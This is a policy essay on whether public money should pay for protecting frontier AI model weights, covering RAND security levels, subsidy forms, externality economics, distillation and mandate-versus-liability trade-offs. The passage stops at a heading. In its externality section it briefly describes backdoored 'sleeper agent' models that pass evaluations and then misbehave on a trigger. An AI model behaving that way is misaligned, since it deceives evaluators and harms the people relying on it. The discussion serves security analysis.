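# Should taxpayers subsidize security at highly capitalized frontier AI companies?

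## What is being protected, and what counts as a subsidy

Public subsidy for frontier AI security is a proposal for taxpayers to pay part of the cost of protecting the most capable AI models from theft and sabotage. The models belong to a few private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are called frontier AI companies because their systems are at or near the most capable of their time. Foreign intelligence services have reason to want what these companies hold. Supporters of a subsidy argue that a theft would harm the whole country as well as the owner. Opponents reply that investors value the companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. Some security specialists think the main shortage is of vetted people and of knowledge held mostly by governments, rather than of money.

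### Why a copy is worth stealing

A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers. During training, a program gradually adjusts these numbers using enormous quantities of text and other data until the model gives useful answers. The finished numbers, called weights, hold the model's abilities. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model.

Stealing a copy of a model saves the thief the cost of training it, so the savings grow as training becomes more expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), compares the costs of training and running models. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, $78 million would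 have bought a thief more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or over 11 trillion words. These figures are from 2023 and 2024, and the sums are now larger. When Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for the industry in June, it used spending of more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development as a threshold.

Besides the weights, a thief needs chips to run them on and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. A company can monitor its paying customers and cut them off, and it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. As Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, a thief with the weights can remove those safeguards. The owner can't undo the theft, because the thief can make more copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two,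 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that 186-page document, Anthropic expects the temptation to steal model weights to grow because of its own defenses. Stricter customer checks and measures against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers, make it harder to misuse a model through ordinary access, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

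AI companies also have secret research methods, which Thiergart considers harder to guard than model weights because a valuable method may fit in a few lines of code. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend. The files are terabytes in size, and most staff never need to read them in full.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and built a scale that rates a set of protections by which attackers it could stop.

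| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attempts aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Skilled individuals; capable groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
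| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very strongest institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND expects a system at any of the first four levels to be likely to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly do so. It asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and warns that strength in one place does not make up for a gap in another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a first draft of a technical standard, describes the top attacker as the equivalent of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who could work for years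 on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that their state had built up over decades.

The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 and much less about the top of the scale. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, moving from SL3 to SL5 would add little protection. The case for spending on that move, public or private, therefore depends on the intermediate view that SL3 would not stop every attacker but stronger measures could seriously hinder even top-priority state operations.

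### Where the companies stand now

Outsiders have had to estimate where the companies sit on this scale, and the two estimates here are not audits. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the companies, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were far lower. In mid-2026 the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with a measure from the SL4 list, which lets computers run only approved programs. The company also limited how fast data can leave its network, but not yet in hardware, which SL4 requires.

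Anthropic has published the most detail. Its strictest protections in force are called ASL-3, a level on the company's own scale rather than RAND's, though the two scales are close at that level. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes their introduction alongside Claude Opus 4. The company committed to being highly protected against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programs that attack many targets broadly instead of tailoring an attack to one, but not against determined state attackers. The Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy first published by Anthropic (2023), had also excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 the company widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whoever they work for. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats in general, so Anthropic promises somewhat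 less than SL3 on this point.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as relayed by rud.is, again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar of defending against them. This admission is the firmest evidence available about the upper limit of its security, since a company has little to gain by making it. The report is weaker evidence about the lower limit, because outsiders cannot check whether the company defends against the attackers it lists as in scope. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, interprets "corporate espionage teams" to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and argues that the company probably falls short.

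In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms obtained a digital key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Earlier that spring, Anthropic had accidentally exposed information about the same model and the source code of a product. These incidents are better evidence about everyday discipline and suppliers than about how well the weights are protected, though *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats them as proof of a low security baseline.

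Anthropic's plans show that it still has far to go. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In May 2026, according to its *Previous goals* archive page, it doubted that isolated networks, a central part of SL5, were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of such networks, mainly to measure lost productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on comparable physical protection.

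Other companies have published less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats weight security as a standard component of the policies it compares, but the commitments are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found many promises too vague for outsiders to check. A developer that adopted every best practice among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. Those scores cover risk management as a whole, so they are a poor guide to any one company's weight security. "Near SL3" is a reasonable working estimate for the leading companies, but it is generous for the rest.

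### What SL5 would demand

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force wants the companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard therefore starts with the measures that take longest to prepare.

The chips that run the model would have to block even their host computer from reading their memory, so that data stays encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. Commercial chips do not yet fully offer this. An AI company cannot add the feature to a finished chip, so it must persuade the manufacturer to include it during design.

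Under the software rule, machines inside the sealed zone that holds the weights would run only code that staff had already tested and cryptographically signed. This would inconvenience researchers, who could no longer try out untested code there.

Two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present whenever anyone was in a protected area. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough for those posts and suggest companies may need the government's help.

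Buildings would follow the US construction rules for rooms that hold the country's most sensitive intelligence. They would have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance, and no windows except where safety codes require them.

In daily operations, the whole network would have no connection to the outside world, and large data transfers between sealed zones would use encrypted physical drives. The draft acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Serving the public is even harder. RAND called for more research before companies could run models for customers at SL5, and Thiergart listed whether they could do so at all as an open question.

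### The forms a subsidy can take

In this debate, a subsidy is any public support, in money or in kind, that lowers what a company pays for security. Most proposals take one of seven forms.

- A lump-sum grant is a fixed payment, the same whether the company goes on to spend much or little.
- A matching grant covers a set share of each dollar, so a 25 percent match on $100 million of security spending pays $25 million.
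- Tax relief lets a company set security spending against its tax bill, and the treasury pays by collecting less.
- Recovery through government contracts lets a company build security costs into the price it charges an agency.
- Publicly funded research pays for tools, such as better-protected chips, that several companies could then use.
- Free government services supply the work itself, for example background checks, warnings about attackers, or trial attacks by state experts.
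- Government-owned facilities give companies the use of secure buildings that the state pays for and keeps.

Grants appear in a public budget as spending. Tax relief and cost recovery through contracts are harder to see, and a reader of company accounts might miss them. In doubtful cases, whether there is a subsidy depends on the price. An agency gives no subsidy if it tests a company's defenses and bills the company for the full cost, or if it buys AI services at the market rate.

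Two of the measures Thiergart suggested to policymakers in 2025, public funding for the work and trial attacks by the intelligence agencies, are plainly subsidies. She also suggested cheaper electricity for companies that reach a given security level, which is a subsidy if the public covers the difference. Her proposed exemption from building regulations would cost the treasury nothing, though it may harm the people the regulations protect. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, lists another measure, research partnerships between industry and government agencies such as DARPA, which funds advanced research for the US military.

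### Three questions in one

"Should taxpayers subsidize security at these companies?" runs together whether the companies need more security, who should supply it, and who should pay.

RAND says that its levels match protections to attackers and do not determine how much protection a model should have. That depends on the model. Guarding a copy of the weights has no benefit once the developer has released them to the public. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online essay, judges SL3 appropriate for the models of its day, because the danger it stresses is that criminals will steal the weights and spread them. The essay adds that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone while less careful rivals press ahead. Thiergart and colleagues argue that SL5 is needed mainly when a company is close to automating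 AI research. The public may well need more security, then, than any single company has reason to buy.

Who provides security is a separate question from who pays for it. RAND expects that SL5 will probably require help from the national security community, which has the necessary skills, but that help need not be free. Government experts could inspect a data center and bill the company, or a company could hire a private contractor and claim half the bill from the state. Much of the advocacy does not make this distinction. For example, *Closing the AI Security Gap* asks for technical expertise and financial support from the US government in a single phrase.

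The remaining question is whether public money, in any of the seven forms, should pay part of the cost of moving a frontier AI company from roughly SL3 toward SL4 or SL5 when its owners could raise the money themselves.

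## Is protecting model weights a public good?

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can be excluded. Markets supply too little of such goods because people who can't be excluded have little reason to pay. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the decision that causes it. Private goods can have externalities. A dose of flu vaccine is a private good, because only one person can use it and a pharmacist can refuse to sell it, but it also protects the people around the patient.

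Writing on computer security often blurs the two ideas. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, quotes a passage that ranks cybersecurity with basic research as a public good, and criticizes a 2010 book on cyber war for mentioning market failure in passing without explaining it. Writing on AI can easily be just as loose, because "security" covers quite different things.

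| What someone provides | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the provider shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and locks at one company's data center | Yes | Yes | Private good with outside benefits |
| National security | No | No | Public good |
| Published security research | No | No | Public good |
| Threat warnings shared among a few firms | No | Yes | Club good |

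Protecting model weights is a private good that contributes to a public one. Guards at one company can't protect a rival at the same time, and the company decides which building they guard. But if they keep a hostile army from stealing the model, every resident is safer, including those who have never used the company's products, and nobody could sell that safety to some residents and withhold it from their neighbors. The case for public concern depends on how large this contribution is.

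Security research fits the definition of a public good better than protecting the weights themselves does. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage proposes public and philanthropic support for confidential computing, the chip-level encryption that SL5 would require, and for open, well-documented code libraries that would let a company's staff query and adjust a model without being able to copy it out. Any developer could use the results, including rivals of whoever funded them, so no single company would capture the full benefit. Research that a company keeps secret is not a public good, because the company can exclude others from using it.

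Warnings about attacks are only partly a public good. In February 2026, Anthropic was sharing technical signs of attack with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A warning is as useful to the tenth recipient as to the first, but the sender chooses who receives it. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) found that such sharing can benefit every member, but that without some added incentive each firm tries to free-ride on the others' spending and keeps its own information to itself.

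### The argument from outside harm

The case for public concern about weights needs an externality, and has three steps:

1. Theft of a frontier model, or tampering with it, would harm people beyond the company.
2. The company does not bear that harm.
3. So the company spends less on security than would be best for everyone.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, illustrates the first two steps in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. In the example, a foreign adversary plants a backdoor in an AI system during peacetime, intending to use it in a war. The backdoor is a hidden behavior that lies dormant until a particular input triggers it. Until then, the model answers normally, customers keep paying and the company's profits don't suffer. When the adversary triggers the backdoor, it harms whoever is relying on the system, which might by then include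 the armed forces.

The technique is plausible. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes "sleeper agent" models, which researchers trained to look harmless in evaluations and misbehave afterwards. The attacker in Nevo's example has to alter the weights rather than copy them, but strictly limiting access to the weights helps prevent both.

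When a model is stolen, the harm to people outside the company comes from what the new owner does with it. The Cipher Brief expects that Beijing would use stolen models to improve its military and its hacking of US infrastructure, and to speed up its own AI research. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. The study found that the military was seeking to build AI into command, surveillance and targeting, in part with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A military that is already buying AI would have a use for a better model, though the procurement records can't show how much extra damage the better model would do.

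The size of the harm is the weakest part of the first step. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with US industries that already have compulsory security rules. Officials worried about chemical plants could cite the more than 89 million Americans who live or work within two miles of one. Mitch and colleagues concede that AI has little precedent for a private company's security lapse doing great harm to society.

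On the second step, Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a hack, in which case users and national security could suffer while the company loses neither money nor reputation. Even a theft that everyone knew about might cost the owner little. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A previously unreleased model that beat everything on the market might be an exception, but Banerjee assumes that the owner would then release its own best model and undercut the thief. The Cipher Brief, however, warns that Chinese firms could use stolen models to build small, cheap ones and take customers from American companies. The company would therefore bear some of the harm from a theft, so the second step is too strong as stated. The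 argument needs only the weaker claim that the company bears only part of the harm.

*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, describes private underinvestment in cybersecurity as potentially rational because others bear part of the damage.

### How big the shortfall could be

Gordon and Loeb, two professors of accounting, published a model in 2002 of how much a firm should spend to protect its information. In 2015, with Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, they added harm to outsiders. The model needs four quantities:

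- v is the chance of a successful theft if the company spends nothing extra.
- L is the loss if the theft happens.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- a measures how much each dollar of that spending achieves.

In one common version, spending cuts the chance of theft from v to v/(1 + az). The company wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

vL/(1 + az) + z

It should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected loss. That point comes when avL/(1 + az)² = 1, which gives

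z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a

If avL is 1 or less, the best extra spending is zero, because even the first dollar saves no more than it costs.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of outside harm. The chance of theft is 20 percent, and 1/a is $50 million, so the first $50 million of spending halves that chance. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. If the company counts only its own loss, it should spend about $266 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 3.2 percent. If the whole $100 billion is counted, the best amount to spend is $950 million, which lowers the chance to 1 percent.

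The company has good financial reason to stop at $266 million. Spending $950 million instead would cost it another $684 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $216 million, leaving it $468 million worse off. But other people's expected losses would fall by about $1.9 billion, so the extra spending would bring a combined net gain of nearly $1.5 billion.

Different assumptions give very different gaps, in millions of dollars:

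| Assumptions | Best for the company | Best for everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loses $10 billion, others $90 billion | 266 | 950 | 684 |
| Company loses $10 billion, others $1 billion | 266 | 282 | 15 |
| Company loses $90 billion, others $10 billion | 899 | 950 | 51 |
| As in the first row, but 1/a is $3 billion | 0 | 4,746 | 4,746 |

If the outside harm is only $1 billion, spending the extra $15 million would leave society less than $1 million better off, which would hardly cover the cost of running a government program. So the argument for public concern depends on the outside harm being large compared with the company's own loss.

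The last row is closer to the problem of stopping top state attackers, where each dollar achieves much less. The company's expected loss is $2 billion, and the first $3 billion of extra spending would only halve it, so the company does best to spend nothing extra. Society's expected loss is $20 billion, which makes it worth spending nearly $5 billion. But if halving the risk cost more than $20 billion, extra spending would be a waste for society too. This matches the view of the experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

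Gordon and colleagues found that, for the kinds of security they considered, outside harm never raises the best level of spending by more than about 37 percent of the expected outside loss. This limits the shortfall to about $6.7 billion in the first row, but the actual gap is far smaller, so the limit is little use as an estimate.

The model has other limits. The chance of theft depends only on the company's spending, whereas a real intelligence service would try harder or switch methods. The model also assumes that security improves smoothly with spending, though eight independent layers of defense may do little until most of them are in place. And it counts only money, leaving out research time lost to security rules. The model is useful for showing how the gap arises and what would have to be true for it to be large.

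### What companies would protect anyway

Mitch and colleagues set out the objection that AI companies already have strong reasons to guard their property. The leading developers have money and technical skill, their reputations are at stake, and several have published commitments to tighten security as their models improve. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might lose far more than $10 billion if its best model leaked. In the third row of the table, where the company would suffer 90 percent of the harm, it spends almost as much without outside help as the public would want.

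A company's losses from theft depend on who the thief is. A competitor who sells a copied model takes the company's customers, but a foreign army that secretly uses the model for hacking or targeting might not reduce the company's sales at all. A self-interested company should therefore protect its models fairly well against industrial spies and much less well against states. Anthropic's published commitments roughly fit this pattern, but that isn't conclusive, because a company that didn't know how to stop a state would make the same commitments.

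Nevo's evidence that companies were doing too little is now dated. The IFP essay noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures. The leading companies are now closer to SL3.

Another difficulty is that a thief may have several targets to choose from. Brundage judged in 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Suppose three companies hold similar models, and each has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model leaks is 49 percent. If one company cuts its risk to 1 percent, the chance of a leak somewhere falls only to 37 percent. It falls to 3 percent if all three do the same. If the thief moves on to the easiest target, one company's effort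 achieves even less.

Mitch and colleagues describe the same problem in the electricity grid, where one badly protected utility can endanger the whole system. In AI, the public likewise gets little from one very secure company if the others are careless, so a single company's spending cannot prevent the $90 billion of outside harm in the example.

### Copying a model through its answers

Guarding weights does nothing to stop distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term originally meant training the weaker model to match the probabilities that the stronger one gives to its possible outputs. A rival with a paid account usually sees only the answers. LawAI, a legal research institute, rejects the word "theft" because the distiller never breaks in to download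 the weights, and the model remains a black box.

Distillation is widespread. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax alone made over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly warned about such campaigns. CyberScoop reported that the agencies regard distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents it as one way Chinese developers try to make up for US limits on chip exports.

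Distillation makes protecting model weights less valuable, because protection prevents only the harm that a distilled copy couldn't do. Suppose distilled copies would cause $60 billion of the $90 billion in harm to outsiders anyway. Protecting the weights would then save outsiders only $30 billion. If the company's own loss stays at $10 billion, the best level of security spending for society drops from $950 million to about $582 million.

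How far it drops in practice depends on how much of a model's ability survives the copying. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but can preserve selected skills in smaller models that are cheaper to run. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted by Defense One (2026), also concedes that the copies fall short of the original. That concession carries some weight because the memo was meant to raise the alarm about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the copies' abilities may not last as companies get better at detecting the campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal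 AI secrets* (2026).

*The Distillation Game* (2026) found that the copying worked well on easy problems and poorly on hard ones. It trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the model's score rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and final answers alone. On MATH, a harder test, it scored between 12 and 16 percent after training on worked solutions and 11 percent after training on questions and answers alone. A larger model would probably learn more, so the result doesn't set a limit on what a well-funded Chinese laboratory could do.

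People who know the industry disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks its effect has been oversold and that cutting off access would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories. If the official is right, guarding weights protects less than it seems to, because rivals already get much of the benefit through distillation. If the others are right, the weights still hold a good deal that rivals can't easily get.

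Two kinds of harm remain whatever the answer. Outsiders can't query a model that the company has never released, and The Cipher Brief considers these internal models the greater risk. Distillation also doesn't let anyone plant Nevo's backdoor in the original model. A thief with the weights could also distill the model freely, because the owner would have no accounts to close, and could see its full output probabilities.

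Like weight theft, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures, as the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* points out. This weakens the case for heavily guarding models that anyone can already query, but leaves the case for guarding unreleased models largely intact.

### Whether better security speeds up the race

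Securing weights may also harm outsiders by giving rival countries a stronger reason to rush. If a rival can copy the winning model within weeks, being first brings only a short lead and coming second isn't so bad. Secure weights make the lead last longer, which raises the stakes for both countries. Suppose a government values each month of sole possession at $5 billion. A two-month lead is then worth $10 billion and a twelve-month lead $60 billion, and for the larger prize the government might well accept a less careful development program. The public would bear much of the risk from that haste, and counting this risk lowers the level of security spending that is best for everyone.

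The opposite effect is at least as plausible. A developer that expects its weights to leak gains nothing by pausing to test a dangerous model, because a rival can take the untested version and carry on, whereas a secure lead gives it time to be careful. The Cipher Brief also warns that stolen internal models, some of them designed to automate AI research, could help Chinese developers build the next generation. If that helped them catch up, the leader would feel more pressure to rush.

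Both arguments are based on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements. The outcome depends largely on what the leader does with its lead, since a company that uses the extra months only to get further ahead will make its rivals more anxious. The racing argument is therefore a reason to care how companies use the time they gain from better security. It is too speculative to justify leaving the weights exposed, especially since the harm from a backdoor doesn't depend on who is ahead.

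Nevo's IFP essay recommends developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later which systems need them, which would postpone part of the problem. Until someone uses the tools, they don't make anyone's lead more durable, so they should add little to the pressure to race. But developing them might give a foreign intelligence service a reason to steal what it can before the stronger protections arrive.

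## If the public benefits, must the public pay?

Even if the theft of a frontier model would do great harm outside the company, and companies spend too little to prevent it, it doesn't follow that taxpayers should make up the difference. A factory that dumps waste into a river also spends too little on keeping the river clean, but governments usually order it to stop or fine it instead of buying its filters. Governments do often buy flu vaccines, however. Both cases involve externalities, and an economist can work out the best amount of filtering or vaccination without deciding who should pay.

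So the case for a subsidy needs a further premise. It could be that, in fairness, someone other than the company ought to bear the cost, or that the methods of making the company pay wouldn't work. Either would be enough, but supporters have to defend it separately from the claim that companies underspend.

### Mandate, liability and subsidy

A mandate legally requires a company to meet a security standard, and liability makes it compensate the people harmed by a theft. In principle, either can raise security spending as much as a subsidy can. In the earlier invented example, the company bears $10 billion of a $100 billion loss, so it does best to spend $266 million on security, while the best amount for society is $950 million.

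Under a mandate, the company spends $950 million because the law requires it. Under full liability, the company would bear the whole $100 billion loss itself, so spending $950 million becomes its cheapest choice. A subsidy lowers the price of security. A company that bears a tenth of the harm will buy the full amount only if it pays a tenth of the cost, so the government has to cover the other 90 percent with a matching grant.

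The table gives the results in millions of dollars. The company's cost includes its security spending, its own expected loss from theft and any damages it expects to pay.

| Policy | Security spending | Cost to the company | Cost to taxpayers | Uncompensated harm to outsiders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 582 | 0 | 2,846 | 3,428 |
| Mandate | 950 | 1,050 | 0 | 900 | 1,950 |
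| Full liability | 950 | 1,950 | 0 | 0 | 1,950 |
| 90 percent matching grant | 950 | 195 | 855 | 900 | 1,950 |

All three policies bring the total down to $1.95 billion. Compared with no policy, the company loses $468 million under the mandate and nearly $1.4 billion under liability, but gains $387 million under the grant. About $240 million of the grant pays for security that the company would have bought anyway. A government that knew all these numbers could get the same result by paying $468 million on condition that the company spend $950 million. In practice, only the company has a good idea of its own figures, and it gains by exaggerating how much help it needs.

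The company may not bear the full cost either. If a mandate applies to every developer, they can all raise prices, and customers end up paying part of it.

Mitch and colleagues compared a mandate with three gentler approaches: security conditions for selling to the federal government, industry-run certification, and voluntary cooperation. They judged that the mandate would achieve the most security and put the heaviest burden on companies. Their ranking is an informed judgment based on expert interviews and seven existing US compliance regimes.

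A mandate works best when the regulator knows what to require. That is plausible for SL3, but nobody has yet built an SL5 system or knows how to, so requiring one would in effect be a ban. A mandate can also be very expensive for the company. In the harder variant of the example, where the first $3 billion of spending only halves the risk, requiring the best level for society would leave the company about $3.5 billion worse off.

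Under liability, the regulator doesn't have to choose the security measures. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that if government evaluators found catastrophic risks that well outweighed a model's usefulness, its makers could face claims large enough to bankrupt even the biggest companies. But bankruptcy makes liability less effective, because a company can't lose more than it has. If the company in the example were worth only $50 billion, it would spend $657 million on security instead of $950 million.

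Secrecy is a worse problem, because a spy agency that quietly copies the weights leaves nobody with a reason to sue. If the stolen model later improves a foreign army's targeting, plaintiffs would struggle to prove which losses came from the theft. If only one theft in ten led to a successful claim, the company would spend about $386 million on security.

Companies may also expect the government to rescue them from liability. In 1957 Congress backed nuclear operators with government indemnities for accidents, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it capped the airlines' liability at their insurance coverage. So liability is a poor way to make companies guard against foreign intelligence services, though it may work well enough for criminals who publish what they steal. The practical argument for subsidy is strongest at the highest security levels on RAND's scale, where regulators don't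 yet know what to require and the harm would rarely come before a court.

### Who ought to pay

On one view, whoever creates a danger should pay to contain it. People who store explosives have to pay for a secure building, even though thieves would be the ones misusing the contents. By the same reasoning, an AI company should pay for all its own security, because it decides to train a frontier model, keeps the weights on computers it controls, and earns money from them.

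One reply is that the company isn't the attacker. A foreign government plans the theft and does the harm, and the law expects a shopkeeper to lock the door but not to hold off an army. This reply is weak for ordinary theft, which a company that knowingly builds a valuable target can foresee. It gets stronger as attackers become more capable, because the cost of defense then depends increasingly on a foreign government's ability and determination, which the company can't control. A government that urges its companies to stay ahead of China also shares some responsibility for creating the target.

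Another view is that whoever benefits should pay. In the example, outsiders get 90 percent of the benefit of the extra $684 million in security spending, so they would owe $616 million of it. Since nobody can bill them individually for being safer, the state would collect the money in taxes.

But people don't normally owe money for being spared a harm. A household downstream of a factory doesn't owe it a fee for not polluting the water. The principle would also give the company with the most dangerous model the strongest claim to a subsidy. If a stolen model would do $990 billion of harm to outsiders instead of $90 billion, their share of the bill would rise to 99 percent. The principle is more convincing when a company gives the public something besides protection from its own product, such as security tools that everyone can use.

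The third view is that the state should pay for defense against foreign states. Taxes fund the navy, and nobody expects a port to buy its own warships. Under this view, an AI company would pay to keep out criminals, and the public would pay for the additional protection against intelligence services. The line would fall somewhere around SL4 on RAND's scale of security levels.

The same measures often stop both criminals and foreign spies. An isolated network keeps out a criminal gang as well as a spy agency, so a company could describe almost any security expense as national defense. The state can also do its duty without paying for the company's security, by arresting spies, warning the company or threatening retaliation. Banks and telephone companies already face hackers who work for foreign governments, and they mostly pay for their own defenses.

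### Airports

Before the 2001 attacks, federal rules made US airlines responsible for screening passengers, and the airlines hired contractors to do it. An airline had reason to buy the cheapest acceptable service, because passengers didn't choose flights by the quality of the checkpoint and a failure could harm people who had never flown with it. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act of November 2001 gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA employs the screeners at most airports and uses contractors at a few.

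Passengers pay part of the cost through a ticket fee, which rose to $5.60 for a one-way trip in 2014, and general taxpayers cover the rest. For more than a decade after the government took over screening, Congress also charged the airlines, with the total capped at what they had paid for it in 2000. Under a similar arrangement in the example, the state would supply $950 million of security and charge the company the $266 million it would have spent anyway, so taxpayers would pay only for the extra protection.

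As with airlines, a careless AI company can endanger people who have no dealings with it. But airline passengers are among the first people at risk from a hijacking, so a ticket fee charges them for their own protection. A person who pays for an AI chatbot is in no more danger from stolen weights than a neighbor who doesn't. A security fee on AI subscriptions would raise money from the industry, but it couldn't be justified as a charge on the people who are protected.

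Airport screening also differs from AI security in that it happens at a checkpoint, is much the same from one airport to another, and doesn't require the screener to know how an aircraft flies. The measures in the draft SL5 standard apply throughout a company's daily work, and federal employees who took them all over would be running much of the company. The airport precedent therefore gives some support for having the government handle separate tasks, such as background checks, but little for a federal takeover of all the security work.

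### Defense contractors

A company that handles classified information for the US government has to follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a set of federal regulations. The company supplies the guards, locked rooms and approved computers. Federal purchasing rules let it charge reasonable security expenses, including guards' wages, to its government contracts. The agency pays these expenses directly if the contract reimburses costs, and the company can allow for them in its bid if the price is fixed.

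Taxpayers pay in the end, but as customers, to protect secrets that the government owns and asked the company to hold. That is a good reason to pay, but it mostly doesn't apply to AI companies, which own their weights and would have to protect them even without government contracts.

AI companies also sell mostly to businesses and the public. A contractor normally spreads company-wide costs over all its business, so government contracts cover only their share. Suppose an AI company spends $950 million on security and makes 10 percent of its sales under government contracts that reimburse costs. Those contracts would cover about $95 million, and other customers and investors would cover the remaining $855 million. Under the 90 percent matching grant, the government would pay the $855 million instead. The government's share through contracts may be even smaller than 10 percent, because agencies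 often buy commercial software at the market price without examining the seller's costs.

The precedent does fit a model that a company builds or adapts for classified work. It also fits if the government wants to use a model and therefore asks the company to guard it more heavily than the law requires. In both cases, the government is a customer with special requirements and should pay for them.

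The government could use the contractor system without a grant by attaching security conditions to its purchases. Mitch and colleagues point out that these conditions would bind only the developers that choose to sell to the government, and that strict conditions could drive developers away. If the extra security cost a company $684 million and its federal contracts brought in $500 million, giving up the contracts would be cheaper.

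### Nuclear power plants

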